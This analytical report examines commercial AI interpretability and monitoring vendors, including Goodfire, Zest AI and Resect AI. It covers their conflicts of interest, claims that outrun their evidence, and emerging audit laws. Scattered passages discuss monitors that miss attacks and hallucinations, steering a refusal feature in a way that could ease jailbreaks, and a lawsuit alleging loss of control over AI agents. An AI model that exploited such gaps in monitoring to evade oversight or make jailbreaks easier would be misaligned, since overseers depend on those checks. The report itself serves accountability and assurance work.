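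The reported price of over $5 billion is more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the dependence argument, because OpenAI was interested in a tool that could show what had gone wrong with its own models. But it wanted the tool for private use. If it had bought Goodfire, outsiders could not have treated Goodfire's findings about OpenAI's models as independent, and other developers would have hesitated to give Goodfire access to theirs. A startup that might sell itself to a developer for billions also has less reason to worry about what a few banks and retailers think of its reports.

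*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. It also suggests a public register of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer, limits on selling other services to a company under audit, and disclosure of the terms when the client pays. Goodfire doesn't present itself as an auditor, so these rules wouldn't apply to it. The rule on shares also wouldn't fit, because it concerns auditors who own part of a developer, and here a developer, Anthropic, owns part of Goodfire. But a vendor whose evidence goes to risk committees could easily adopt the disclosure rules.

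### Does public benefit status help?

Goodfire's status as a public benefit corporation gives outsiders little protection. In Delaware, where many such companies incorporate, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this, but generally only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. The company must also report to its shareholders every two years on its progress. A loan applicant or customer harmed by a flattering assurance report has no claim under these rules.

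Goodfire's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors legal cover for turning down profitable work. If the board refused to sell a training method it thought dangerous and investors complained, it could point to the company's purpose. Hiding what its tools find would also fit poorly with Goodfire's purpose of advancing the understanding of AI. But the status allows this restraint without enforcing it. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations too, so the label doesn't distinguish a vendor from the developers whose models it might examine.

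### The case against dependence

Vendors can reply, with good reason, that buyers themselves lose when AI fails. Contrary Research notes that Google lost more than $100 billion in market value in early 2023 after its Bard chatbot gave a wrong answer, and that Character AI faces lawsuits claiming its chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old to kill himself. It also reports that 47 per cent of organisations have had at least one negative consequence from generative AI. A company facing such losses wants to find faults before its customers do, and it will soon drop a vendor that misses them.

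The reply is strong when failures are public and harm the buyer, but much weaker when the victims never find out about the fault. Both examples involve harm to the company itself, though Google's shares later recovered and the survey figure doesn't show how much the organisations lost.

Vendors can also say that they have reputations to lose. A firm that sells evidence will fail if customers stop believing it, and this should matter more to a startup with one product than to a large software company. In Gujarat, however, an auditor could profit from a reputation for leniency. Whether leniency or rigor is more profitable depends on whether the buyer wants the truth or just a pass. Reputation is also a safeguard only if people with inside knowledge can speak. In the February discussion, a critic said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret.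 McGrath declined to give details but said that such clauses were no longer in the company's default paperwork.

The best part of the reply is that much of the work improves models and has little to do with approving them. Contrary Research cites a finding that 74 per cent of companies had yet to show tangible value from AI in 2024. A company whose chatbot works too poorly to use needs a better chatbot rather than reassurance. Goodfire's field teams, scientific projects and training research all fit this description. McGrath confirmed that training on interpretability was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits. If most of the startups' income comes from this kind of work, the dependence argument applies mainly to the older explanation vendors and to monitoring.

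### The figures that would settle it

Four figures would show how far a vendor depends on deployment seeming safe:

- revenue by product line
- the share of revenue that rises with the customer's traffic
- the share that comes from model developers and from the vendor's own investors
- how many customers renew after the product finds a serious fault, compared with those who renew after a clean result

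Renewal rates would be the strongest evidence, but they need careful interpretation. Suppose 90 per cent of customers renew after a clean result and 60 per cent after a bad one. Some of those who left will have shut the system down, so they have nothing left to examine. Others will have moved to a more lenient vendor, and only these would support the claim that reassurance sells better than fault-finding. A vendor could tell the two groups apart by asking former customers whether they switched vendors.

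None of these figures appears to be public for any vendor. The public figures for Goodfire are prices, a growth rate and valuations. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month. That rate can't have lasted, because it would mean growth of about 500,000-fold in a year, and income can't be estimated from it without a starting figure. The larger explainable-AI vendors have been or are being bought by companies such as Snowflake, Cisco and CrowdStrike, whose accounts are unlikely to show what one product among dozens earns.

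Valuations reflect what investors, or a developer such as OpenAI, expect the technology to be worth. They are little guide to whether a bank would renew its contract after being told that its model was unfit. Before investing, investors can ask how often clients renew after such a finding, and a bank can ask the same before signing.

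## Do vendors' claims go beyond their evidence?

Some vendors' claims clearly do, though by very different amounts. Zest AI tells lenders that its way of explaining credit models is the only defensible one, and supports this partly with a test it ran on its own model. Resect AI promises to prevent a language model's false statements, but press coverage of its launch gives no error rate for the product. Goodfire's researchers are mostly careful, but the company's fundraising pages leave out conditions that its papers state. It is harder to tell whether pressure to make deployment seem safe explains any of these claims, because ordinary marketing would produce much the same ones.

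### Zest AI and "the only defensible way"

Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) is a white paper for lenders who are considering a machine-learning model and worry about the reasons they must give to refused applicants. The company calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain such models' decisions, and says that choosing a more readable model almost always means giving up significant accuracy. It also says that better models have in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40 per cent at no extra risk. Zest bases that figure on its own work with lenders and gives no further details.

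"Only" is too strong, because the two example methods in Regulation B compare the applicant with an average on each input, and neither requires Shapley values.

Zest has a better argument when it says that its reasons come from the model itself. LIME explains a simpler stand-in for the model, while the SHAP algorithm for decision trees calculates Shapley values exactly. For neural networks, Zest uses a related method called Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference applicant to the real one. Software checks only a limited number of points on that path, so the total is approximate, though usually close. Even an exact calculation can give a different leading reason if the comparison group changes.

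Zest cites the FinRegLab study, in which it took part, as outside evidence. Zest quotes the finding that the best tools all used a version of SHAP, but one of the weaker vendor tools did too. Because the researchers hid the vendors' names and Zest doesn't say which results were its own, a lender can't tell how well Zest's tool performed. Zest also writes that no approach to explaining simple or complex models performed better than the best SHAP tool. But on the simple logistic regression, LIME did best on one of the study's two tests.

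Zest then describes its own test, using the example of a loan applicant called Marie. The model gives her a 58 per cent chance of default, and her notice lists recent delinquencies (late payments) as the first reason. That reason is based on three inputs: 5 delinquencies in the last 30 days, 7 in the last 60 and 10 in the last 90. Zest replaces all three with an approved borrower's values, which are zeros in the example, and runs the model again. Marie's estimated risk falls to 27 per cent, and recent delinquencies is no longer the top reason. Zest repeats this with other approved borrowers' values and averages the results. If the score consistently improves and the reason consistently drops out of the top five, Zest counts the reason as validated.

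The fall in risk is useful evidence that the model uses late payments, since changing them would otherwise have left Marie's score the same. Zest also tests whole groups of inputs as lenders print them on notices, which FinRegLab could not do.

The change in ranking is much weaker evidence, because it would happen almost automatically. In the two-input model from the section on lenders' explanations, late payments added 4 points to our applicant's score compared with the average applicant. If we change her number of late payments to 0.5, the average for barely approved people, late payments instead take 1 point off her score and disappear from her list of reasons. A method that didn't use the model and only listed what was unusual about the applicant would also pass this part of the test.

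The test also cannot show that a reason was one of the principal ones, which the law requires. In the same example, the applicant's score would fall by 6 points if she had the utilisation of barely approved people, and by 5 if she had their late payments. A notice that listed only late payments would pass the test, though utilisation mattered more.

Marie is also an unusually good case. Zest reports that, on a real model, replacing applicants' recent delinquencies improved scores by 28 per cent on average. Marie's risk fell from 58 to 27 per cent, an improvement of 53 per cent. If Zest calculates both figures the same way, an average improvement would have left her at about 42 per cent. Zest describes the example as simplified and doesn't say whether a 27 per cent risk would be low enough for a loan. The altered Marie may not resemble any real borrower either, since she has no recent late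 payments but keeps the rest of her file, which may include the overdue bills.

Zest ran this test on its own model and published averages for eight reasons. It didn't report the number of applicants, the share of reasons that failed, or the result for reasons picked at random. A lender's validators could get most of the missing evidence by making the same substitution for reasons the notice left out. If those substitutions lowered the risk as much as the ones for the printed reasons did, the notice would have listed the wrong reasons.

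### Resect AI's promise

Resect AI's claim is simpler. According to GeekWire, it tells publishers, banks, hospitals and others that its software stops fabrications at the source. Its chief executive, Kevin Owens, said in the launch announcement that labels such as "use at your own risk" are incompatible with proper governance. He is right that a disclaimer is no substitute for assurance, but customers who dropped such labels would be relying on his software.

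GeekWire's article contains no test result or error rate. SiliconANGLE reported a benchmark score, but it was for Resect's separate fact-checking models. Resect may have published tests elsewhere, or may do so once its technology is open source.

Goodfire's published work suggests the promise would be hard to keep. Its monitor missed 44 of every 100 hallucinations that its trained model produced. Resect's method may be much better, but to know that, a customer would need the share of hallucinations the software prevents and the share of true statements it changes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 50 are false. Software that caught all 50 but also altered 5 per cent of the true claims would change about 48 correct statements. A hospital might accept that if the software made the model say it was unsure, but could not if it replaced correct doses with wrong ones.

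Resect also promises compliance staff an audit trail. The trail would record only the hallucinations the software caught, so a compliance officer who saw hundreds of successful interventions could easily conclude that the software had missed none.

### Are neural networks "already clean"?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on the company's website. He argues that most neurons have one understandable job, and that researchers have misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

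The best-known piece of that evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped make it famous in a 2020 paper. An older explainer on LessWrong, *what are polysemantic neurons*, says that researchers looked for a quality shared by the images that activated neurons like this one and found only cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the underlying feature.

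He describes a pattern in language models that he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

His estimates look like enormous progress:

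| Model | Year | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | A short explanation written by GPT-4 accounted for over half the variation in the neuron's activity | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of a random sample of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% of neuron poles |

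Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't compare like with like. The two GPT-2 XL rows cover the same model but use different tests. If a neuron responds mainly to words beginning with "pr", and this explains 40 per cent of the variation in its activity, it would have failed in 2023 but could well pass now. Sampling error matters much less, since with a sample of 500 it could plausibly shift the 70 per cent by about 4 points either way.

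The Qwen figure is also a percentage of poles, and each neuron has two. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could be different. Cammarata estimates that about 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs and another 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The percentages depend on the thresholds he chose.

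Some early reactions were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that it might go down as "a major moment in scientific history". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote that it might have been one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he was more careful, warning that Cammarata "may well not be right", or may be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows. Specialists were less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff from outside the field celebrating while interpretability researchers called the work fine.

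According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to mix meanings. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

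Nanda's second objection matters more for assurance. Suppose researchers correctly understand 90 per cent of poles, and some behaviour depends on ten of them. If the gaps are random, the chance that they understand all ten is about 35 per cent. They would also need to understand how the ten work together, which the audit doesn't measure. This partial understanding could still be quite useful to an engineer looking for a fault, but much less useful to a risk committee that wanted to know whether a model could do something dangerous.

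Nanda thinks partial understanding can be useful. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, writes that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps.

Cammarata made weaker claims than some of his admirers did. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. He also calls it "highly speculative" that studying networks this way might be most of what interpretability needs. People still called interpretability all but solved, probably encouraged by the description of networks as "already clean" in the essay's title.

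He works for a firm that sells tools for understanding models, which is relevant when weighing his estimate. His employment doesn't show why he holds his view, which required him to reject an interpretation he had helped to spread. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and as of November a companion paper with the technical details had not yet appeared. Outsiders can check most of the essay's results, unlike Zest's, because GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are open models. A rival team could draw its own sample, write down in advance what counts as one job, and have people who don't know the hypothesis label the neurons.

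### Goodfire's papers and its fundraising pages

Goodfire is the easiest firm to check for overstatement because it publishes so much research and promotional material. In its February 2026 funding announcement, it says twice that it halved a language model's hallucinations, but omits the condition in the paper's abstract that the monitor must be running. The second time, it uses the figure to illustrate how interpretability can change what a model learns, although training alone cut hallucinations by only 10 per cent.

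The announcement also says Goodfire "identified a novel class of Alzheimer's biomarkers" and calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). The marker, DNA fragment length, still needs testing in new patients, so "candidate biomarkers" would have been more accurate.

There is a similar gap between claims and evidence on steering. When Goodfire raised its first funding in 2024, it compared its controls to brain surgery. The next month it published a research report, *understanding and steering llama 3*, which lists among its achievements changing a model's output "while minimizing model performance degradation". This implies that steering can make a model worse, and customers would want to know by how much.

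Goodfire's staff also say things that can't help sales. Goodfire's *intentional design*, an essay published to accompany the 2026 announcement, says that developers have "no way to steer" a model during training and presents Goodfire's method as still in development. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam predicted that no single interpretability tool would win. The episode notes describe a newer method that avoids some faults of sparse autoencoders, on which Goodfire had built Ember. It is easier for a firm to admit such faults once it has moved on to other methods, but customers still learn something from the admission.

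Cammarata's essay, which Goodfire published, is the most striking case of candour because it undercuts the firm's own earlier selling point. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, introducing its interview with Eric Ho, credits Goodfire with "breakthrough results in resolving superposition" using sparse autoencoders. Superposition is the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If Cammarata is right, researchers had mostly misdiagnosed superposition, and the breakthrough solved a problem that hardly existed.

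Other vendors have also disclosed unfavorable findings. Snowflake published the low rate at which its detector's flags were confirmed. Zest acknowledges in its white paper that some uses of Shapley-based methods did badly in the FinRegLab study.

### Marketing, enthusiasm or something else?

Startups in every industry exaggerate, and short formats lose caveats. Ball wrote more excitedly in his post than in his newsletter, though he wasn't selling anything. Goodfire's staff could have lost caveats the same way when they condensed a long paper into one line of a funding announcement. Research enthusiasm can't explain that change, because the paper, written by the people who did the experiment, describes the same result more carefully.

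Enthusiasm explains more about the field as a whole. Astral Codex Ten describes a cycle that began with a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers used sparse autoencoders to find readable features in a very simple language model. Tens of millions of dollars followed. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on simplified models were failing on real ones, and researchers were discouraged again. Much of the early optimism came from people with nothing to sell. Investors may have stayed optimistic longer. Goodfire announced its $50 million round in April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

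If vendors depend on deployment seeming safe, we would expect them to inflate claims about safety more than claims about performance. These cases don't show that. The overstatement that is easiest to measure, Goodfire's claim to have halved hallucinations, is about how well a method works. But there are few cases, so I would not put much weight on the comparison.

The most absolute wording comes from the two firms that sell to compliance departments, which does fit the argument. Zest tells lenders that only one approach is defensible, and Resect tells banks and hospitals that it stops fabrications at the source. Such claims are more useful to a buyer who has to satisfy an examiner than to an engineer. With only two firms, though, the pattern could easily be coincidence.

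Vendors' claims about safety itself are mostly too vague to test for exaggeration. On a page about the safety of Ember, Goodfire says that safety is "fundamental to our mission" and that, before release, it filtered out features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and monitored user inputs and model outputs. The company doesn't say how many features it removed or how often the filters failed.

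The filtering could have failed in at least two ways. It depended on feature labels, which are often unreliable, so a harmful feature with a harmless label could have stayed in. Users also might not have needed a harmful feature to misuse the model. Goodfire had shown that turning up the refusal feature could block jailbreaks, so turning it down might have made them easier. Refusal isn't among the categories Goodfire lists as removed, though the list may be incomplete. The company could have addressed both concerns by publishing the results of trying to misuse Ember with the filters on. Instead, it promises regular safety audits, without saying who would carry them out.

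## Who checks the vendors?

Nobody routinely tests commercial explanation and monitoring tools. US agencies have punished firms for false claims about AI products, but neither of the two main agencies appears to have acted against an explanation or interpretability vendor. New state laws and a White House accord will create more work for independent assessors, but those assessors will mostly examine AI model developers, and none of the rules sets a standard for how accurate an explanation must be.

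### Punishing false claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against firms that advertise deceptively. Its case closest to this trade concerns Workado, which sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI model had written a text. Workado claimed over 98 per cent accuracy on all types of AI-written text, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC said independent testing found the tool 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content, little better than chance.

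Workado said it had developed its AI-text detector from a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the model to classify only academic writing. A probe trained on synthetic messages could likewise fail on real ones, and its vendor could truthfully advertise the probe's score on synthetic messages.

The FTC finalized its order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado may not make claims about how well the product works unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC four annual compliance reports. The terms the FTC announced don't include a fine, but each later breach could cost Workado up to $53,088.

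Vendors can't yet tell how much evidence would be enough. Crowell, a US law firm, expects the standard to require information about how a firm trained and tested its model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025). A claim like Resect AI's promise to stop fabrications at the source would need such evidence.

The Workado case was fairly easy to prove because anyone can collect texts whose authors are known. A regulator could test a monitor in much the same way, using sessions that people have labelled. But the regulator would struggle to show that a lender's software gives false reasons for refusals, because there is no record of the true reasons to compare them with.

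The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. In April 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that human workers were completing. Nate was a private startup, so the SEC can reach the interpretability startups too. Goodfire left a condition off its hallucination figure, but that is a much smaller matter because the company published the condition in its paper.

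### What the new rules require

Governments have also begun to write rules for the people who assess AI systems.

| Rule or plan | Compulsory? | Must the assessor be independent? | Quality of explanation or interpretability tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, for auditors, from 2029 | Yes, though the audited firm may pay | Nothing |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, and pay may not depend on the result | Nothing |
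| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for the largest developers, from 2028 | Yes, and pay may not depend on the result | Nothing in the audit rules |
| White House accord | No | Yes, but without a definition | Nothing, though it covers monitoring |
| EU AI Act | Yes, when its high-risk duties apply | Only for some systems | Requires explanations but sets no accuracy test |
| UK assurance roadmap | No | Not always | Nothing specific |

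AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. The text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from evaluating a system or control that they materially designed, developed or operated for the client, so a vendor that runs a company's monitor could not audit it. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars this only during the audit.

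Registered auditors must also describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy or reliability of their methods. This is the nearest any of the state laws comes to regulating the quality of the tools. But auditors may redact trade secrets, and the law sets no standard for that basis. A firm that sells software for a bank's own staff to use probably isn't an auditor under the definition, so the rule wouldn't reach most explainable-AI vendors.

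SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Hiring one is voluntary. Organisations applying for approval must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they may take payment from the firms they assess but must be free of those firms' control.

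An early version of the bill would have given developers a strong reason to choose the certifier that was easiest to satisfy. If an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed in a lawsuit over harm that the developer had taken reasonable care. Pillsbury, a law firm, told clients that certification could bring legal protection and a better reputation. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a lawsuit, so a court can still examine how good the audit was.

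Illinois went further. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state to mandate independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. From 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

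The audit mainly checks whether the developer published and followed a safety framework, which the developer writes itself. If a framework relies on probes to catch attempted cyberattacks, the auditor would have to check that the developer ran the probes, but might not have to measure how many attacks the probes missed. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which would give a careful auditor grounds to ask about missed attacks.

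The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed forbids an auditor and the company it audits from holding a financial interest in each other. The governor has since signed the act, and if the enacted text kept this clause, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. The rule in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by contrast, covers only shares held by auditors.

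### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) from The Western Journal, a conservative outlet.

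This wording suits a test of activation monitors better than anything in the state laws. But "as intended" lets the company set its own target, so a monitor intended to catch 60 per cent of attacks passes if it catches 60 per cent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

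CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start before the company has settled the standards they are meant to audit against.

Professional auditors want tighter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the gap in the accord a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Schellman and A-LIGN would both gain customers from such rules, but the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat showed that the argument about undercutting is a good one.

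### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act is the only one of these rules that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. Article 86 lets someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring system, ask the deploying firm for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A reader can judge whether an explanation is clear and meaningful. The article doesn't list fidelity as a requirement, although a court might well find that a false explanation isn't meaningful.

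The Act also requires a conformity assessment, a check against its requirements before a high-risk system goes on sale. For credit scoring, the provider does this check itself. Outside assessors are required mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need them. Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. One provision does apply to vendors. It requires suppliers of tools that go into a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access needed to comply.

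The UK has preferred to build up an assurance profession. Its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance proposed a voluntary code of ethics for providers and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It also noted that assessors often can't get the information they need from the firms they assess. Neither the code nor the fund would let a bank compare two explanation tools.

### Standards, contracts and insurance

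Technical standards could supply the missing test, but the existing ones mostly cover process. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, an accredited body can certify that a company has procedures for handling risk. A company could hold the certificate and still use a poor attribution tool if it followed its procedure for choosing one. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI. One is equivalent to fidelity, requiring that an explanation correctly reflect how the system reached its output, but NIST set no threshold for meeting it.

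A customer can sue a vendor whose product breaks a promise in the contract, but software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability, often at about a year's fees. The monitor on Baseten reportedly costs $185 per million exchanges, so a customer with 100 million exchanges a year would pay $18,500. Under such a cap, the customer could recover at most that amount, even if the monitor missed an attack that cost it millions. The monitor's contracts are not public, so the actual terms may be more generous to the customer. An applicant refused by a lender has no contract with the vendor and would have to pursue the lender.

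Insurers have the best reason of any private party to want an accurate measure of how well a monitor works, because they pay when the measure is wrong. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and several startups now combine insurance with testing. Suppose a company has 100 bad sessions a year, and each one its monitor misses costs $20,000. If the monitor catches 93 per cent, as its vendor claims, the expected loss is $140,000 a year. If it catches only 80 per cent, the expected loss is $400,000. An insurer that based its premium on the vendor's figure would undercharge by $260,000 a year, so it would be willing to spend a good deal on its own test first.

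But insurers only care about losses that turn into claims. A wrong reason on a refusal notice rarely leads to one, so an insurer has little more reason than the lender to look for such errors. In late 2025 some large US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies, which suggests they didn't yet trust anyone's figures enough to price the risk.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

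The outside assessors with the deepest access are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, all appointed by OpenAI. Transluce, a research organisation, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI announced the appointments after California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its agents. According to ITPro, the assessors can see versions of models saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the White House accord.

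Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI, analysing models during training to help with debugging and alignment. Their "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it finds. A vendor with access to a model in training may well find faults that an auditor with a checklist would miss. But the arrangement would be poor assurance, because Goodfire would be helping to repair models that OpenAI describes it as independently assessing, a few months after the two companies discussed a takeover worth billions of dollars.

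METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring doesn't have this problem, since METR doesn't sell monitors. Customers of monitoring vendors have no similar assessment to rely on. A bank can't have METR assess Goodfire or White Circle, and those firms aren't bound by any accord.

### Remedies

Public tests would help buyers who can't judge quality themselves, provided the testers named the vendors, which FinRegLab did not. NIST names the developers of the face-recognition algorithms it tests and publishes their error rates. Its 2019 study of differences between demographic groups covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Developers submit their products because governments and other buyers consult the results. A large bank or the OCC could give vendors the same incentive by saying it would consider only tested tools.

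A public test of explanation tools would need cases where the right answer is known. A laboratory could create such cases by training models that ignore certain inputs altogether. Any tool that listed one of those inputs as a reason would be wrong, whichever comparison group it used. This test would catch only one kind of error, so a tool could pass it and still rank the real reasons badly.

Publishing false-positive rates would address a narrower problem, which is that vendors can choose the tests that make their products look best. Vendors should publish the rate for the whole pipeline and state the threshold, the source of the harmless sessions and who labelled them. Any customer could require this by contract, without a regulator. A vendor with a good product would gain by publishing first, so it is slightly suspicious that vendors generally don't publish these rates, though young firms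 may not have got round to it.

None of the rules described above stops a firm from choosing its own assessor. The Illinois bill and SB 813 forbid pay that depends on the result, but a client who dislikes a report can still hire someone else next year. Suppose an auditor normally has a 10 per cent chance of losing the client after each audit, and a critical report raises that to 40 per cent. An auditor that keeps the client can expect to do ten more audits, so a critical report costs it three audits' worth of income on average. That expected loss gives the auditor much the same reason to be lenient as a bonus for a clean report would, even though no contract mentions it.

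Random assignment from a central pool, part of the Gujarat reform, removes that reason. Illinois could adopt it most easily, because it already requires an audit and few developers earn enough to be covered. The companies would object that a randomly assigned auditor may know nothing about their systems. The state could answer by drawing only from auditors who had passed a competence test, if there were enough of them.

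Separating selling from certifying is the safeguard with the longest record. Bodies that certify management systems must not also advise clients on building them, and since 2002 US law has barred accountants from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. AB 1405 applies the same idea to AI. Strict separation would exclude many of the people who know most about reading a model's internals, because they work for the firms that sell the service. A sensible compromise is for vendors to build the tools and provide evidence, while someone else designs the test and signs the conclusion.

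### Cost, secrecy and immature methods

Testing is cheaper if customers share it. Paying people $50 an hour to label 10,000 harmless sessions, at five minutes each, would cost about $42,000. If 100 customers each did this separately, they would spend $4.2 million in total, whereas 20 vendors splitting the cost of one shared test would each pay about $2,100 for labelling. Running the monitors and updating the test would cost extra. Audits of a whole developer cost far more and would burden small firms most, which is presumably why Illinois exempts them.

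Secrecy is a harder objection, because an attacker who knew how a probe worked could write around it. Vendors therefore shouldn't publish a probe's weights, but its false-positive rate would help an attacker very little. The more serious problem is how much secrecy the assessed firm can impose. The Illinois bill lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and make them work on its premises. The developer publishes the auditor's report but may redact it. AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years. Governments have been secretive too. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework under which the government reviews advanced models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

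The objection that the methods are immature is partly right. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor who certified a model as safe today would be claiming more than anyone can show. A weak standard might also be worse than none if a risk committee looked no further once a model had passed.

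An assessor can measure how well a monitor works even if the science is unsettled, as long as the assessor has a set of sessions with agreed labels and keeps it from the vendor. Tools that detect personal data would be the easiest to start with.
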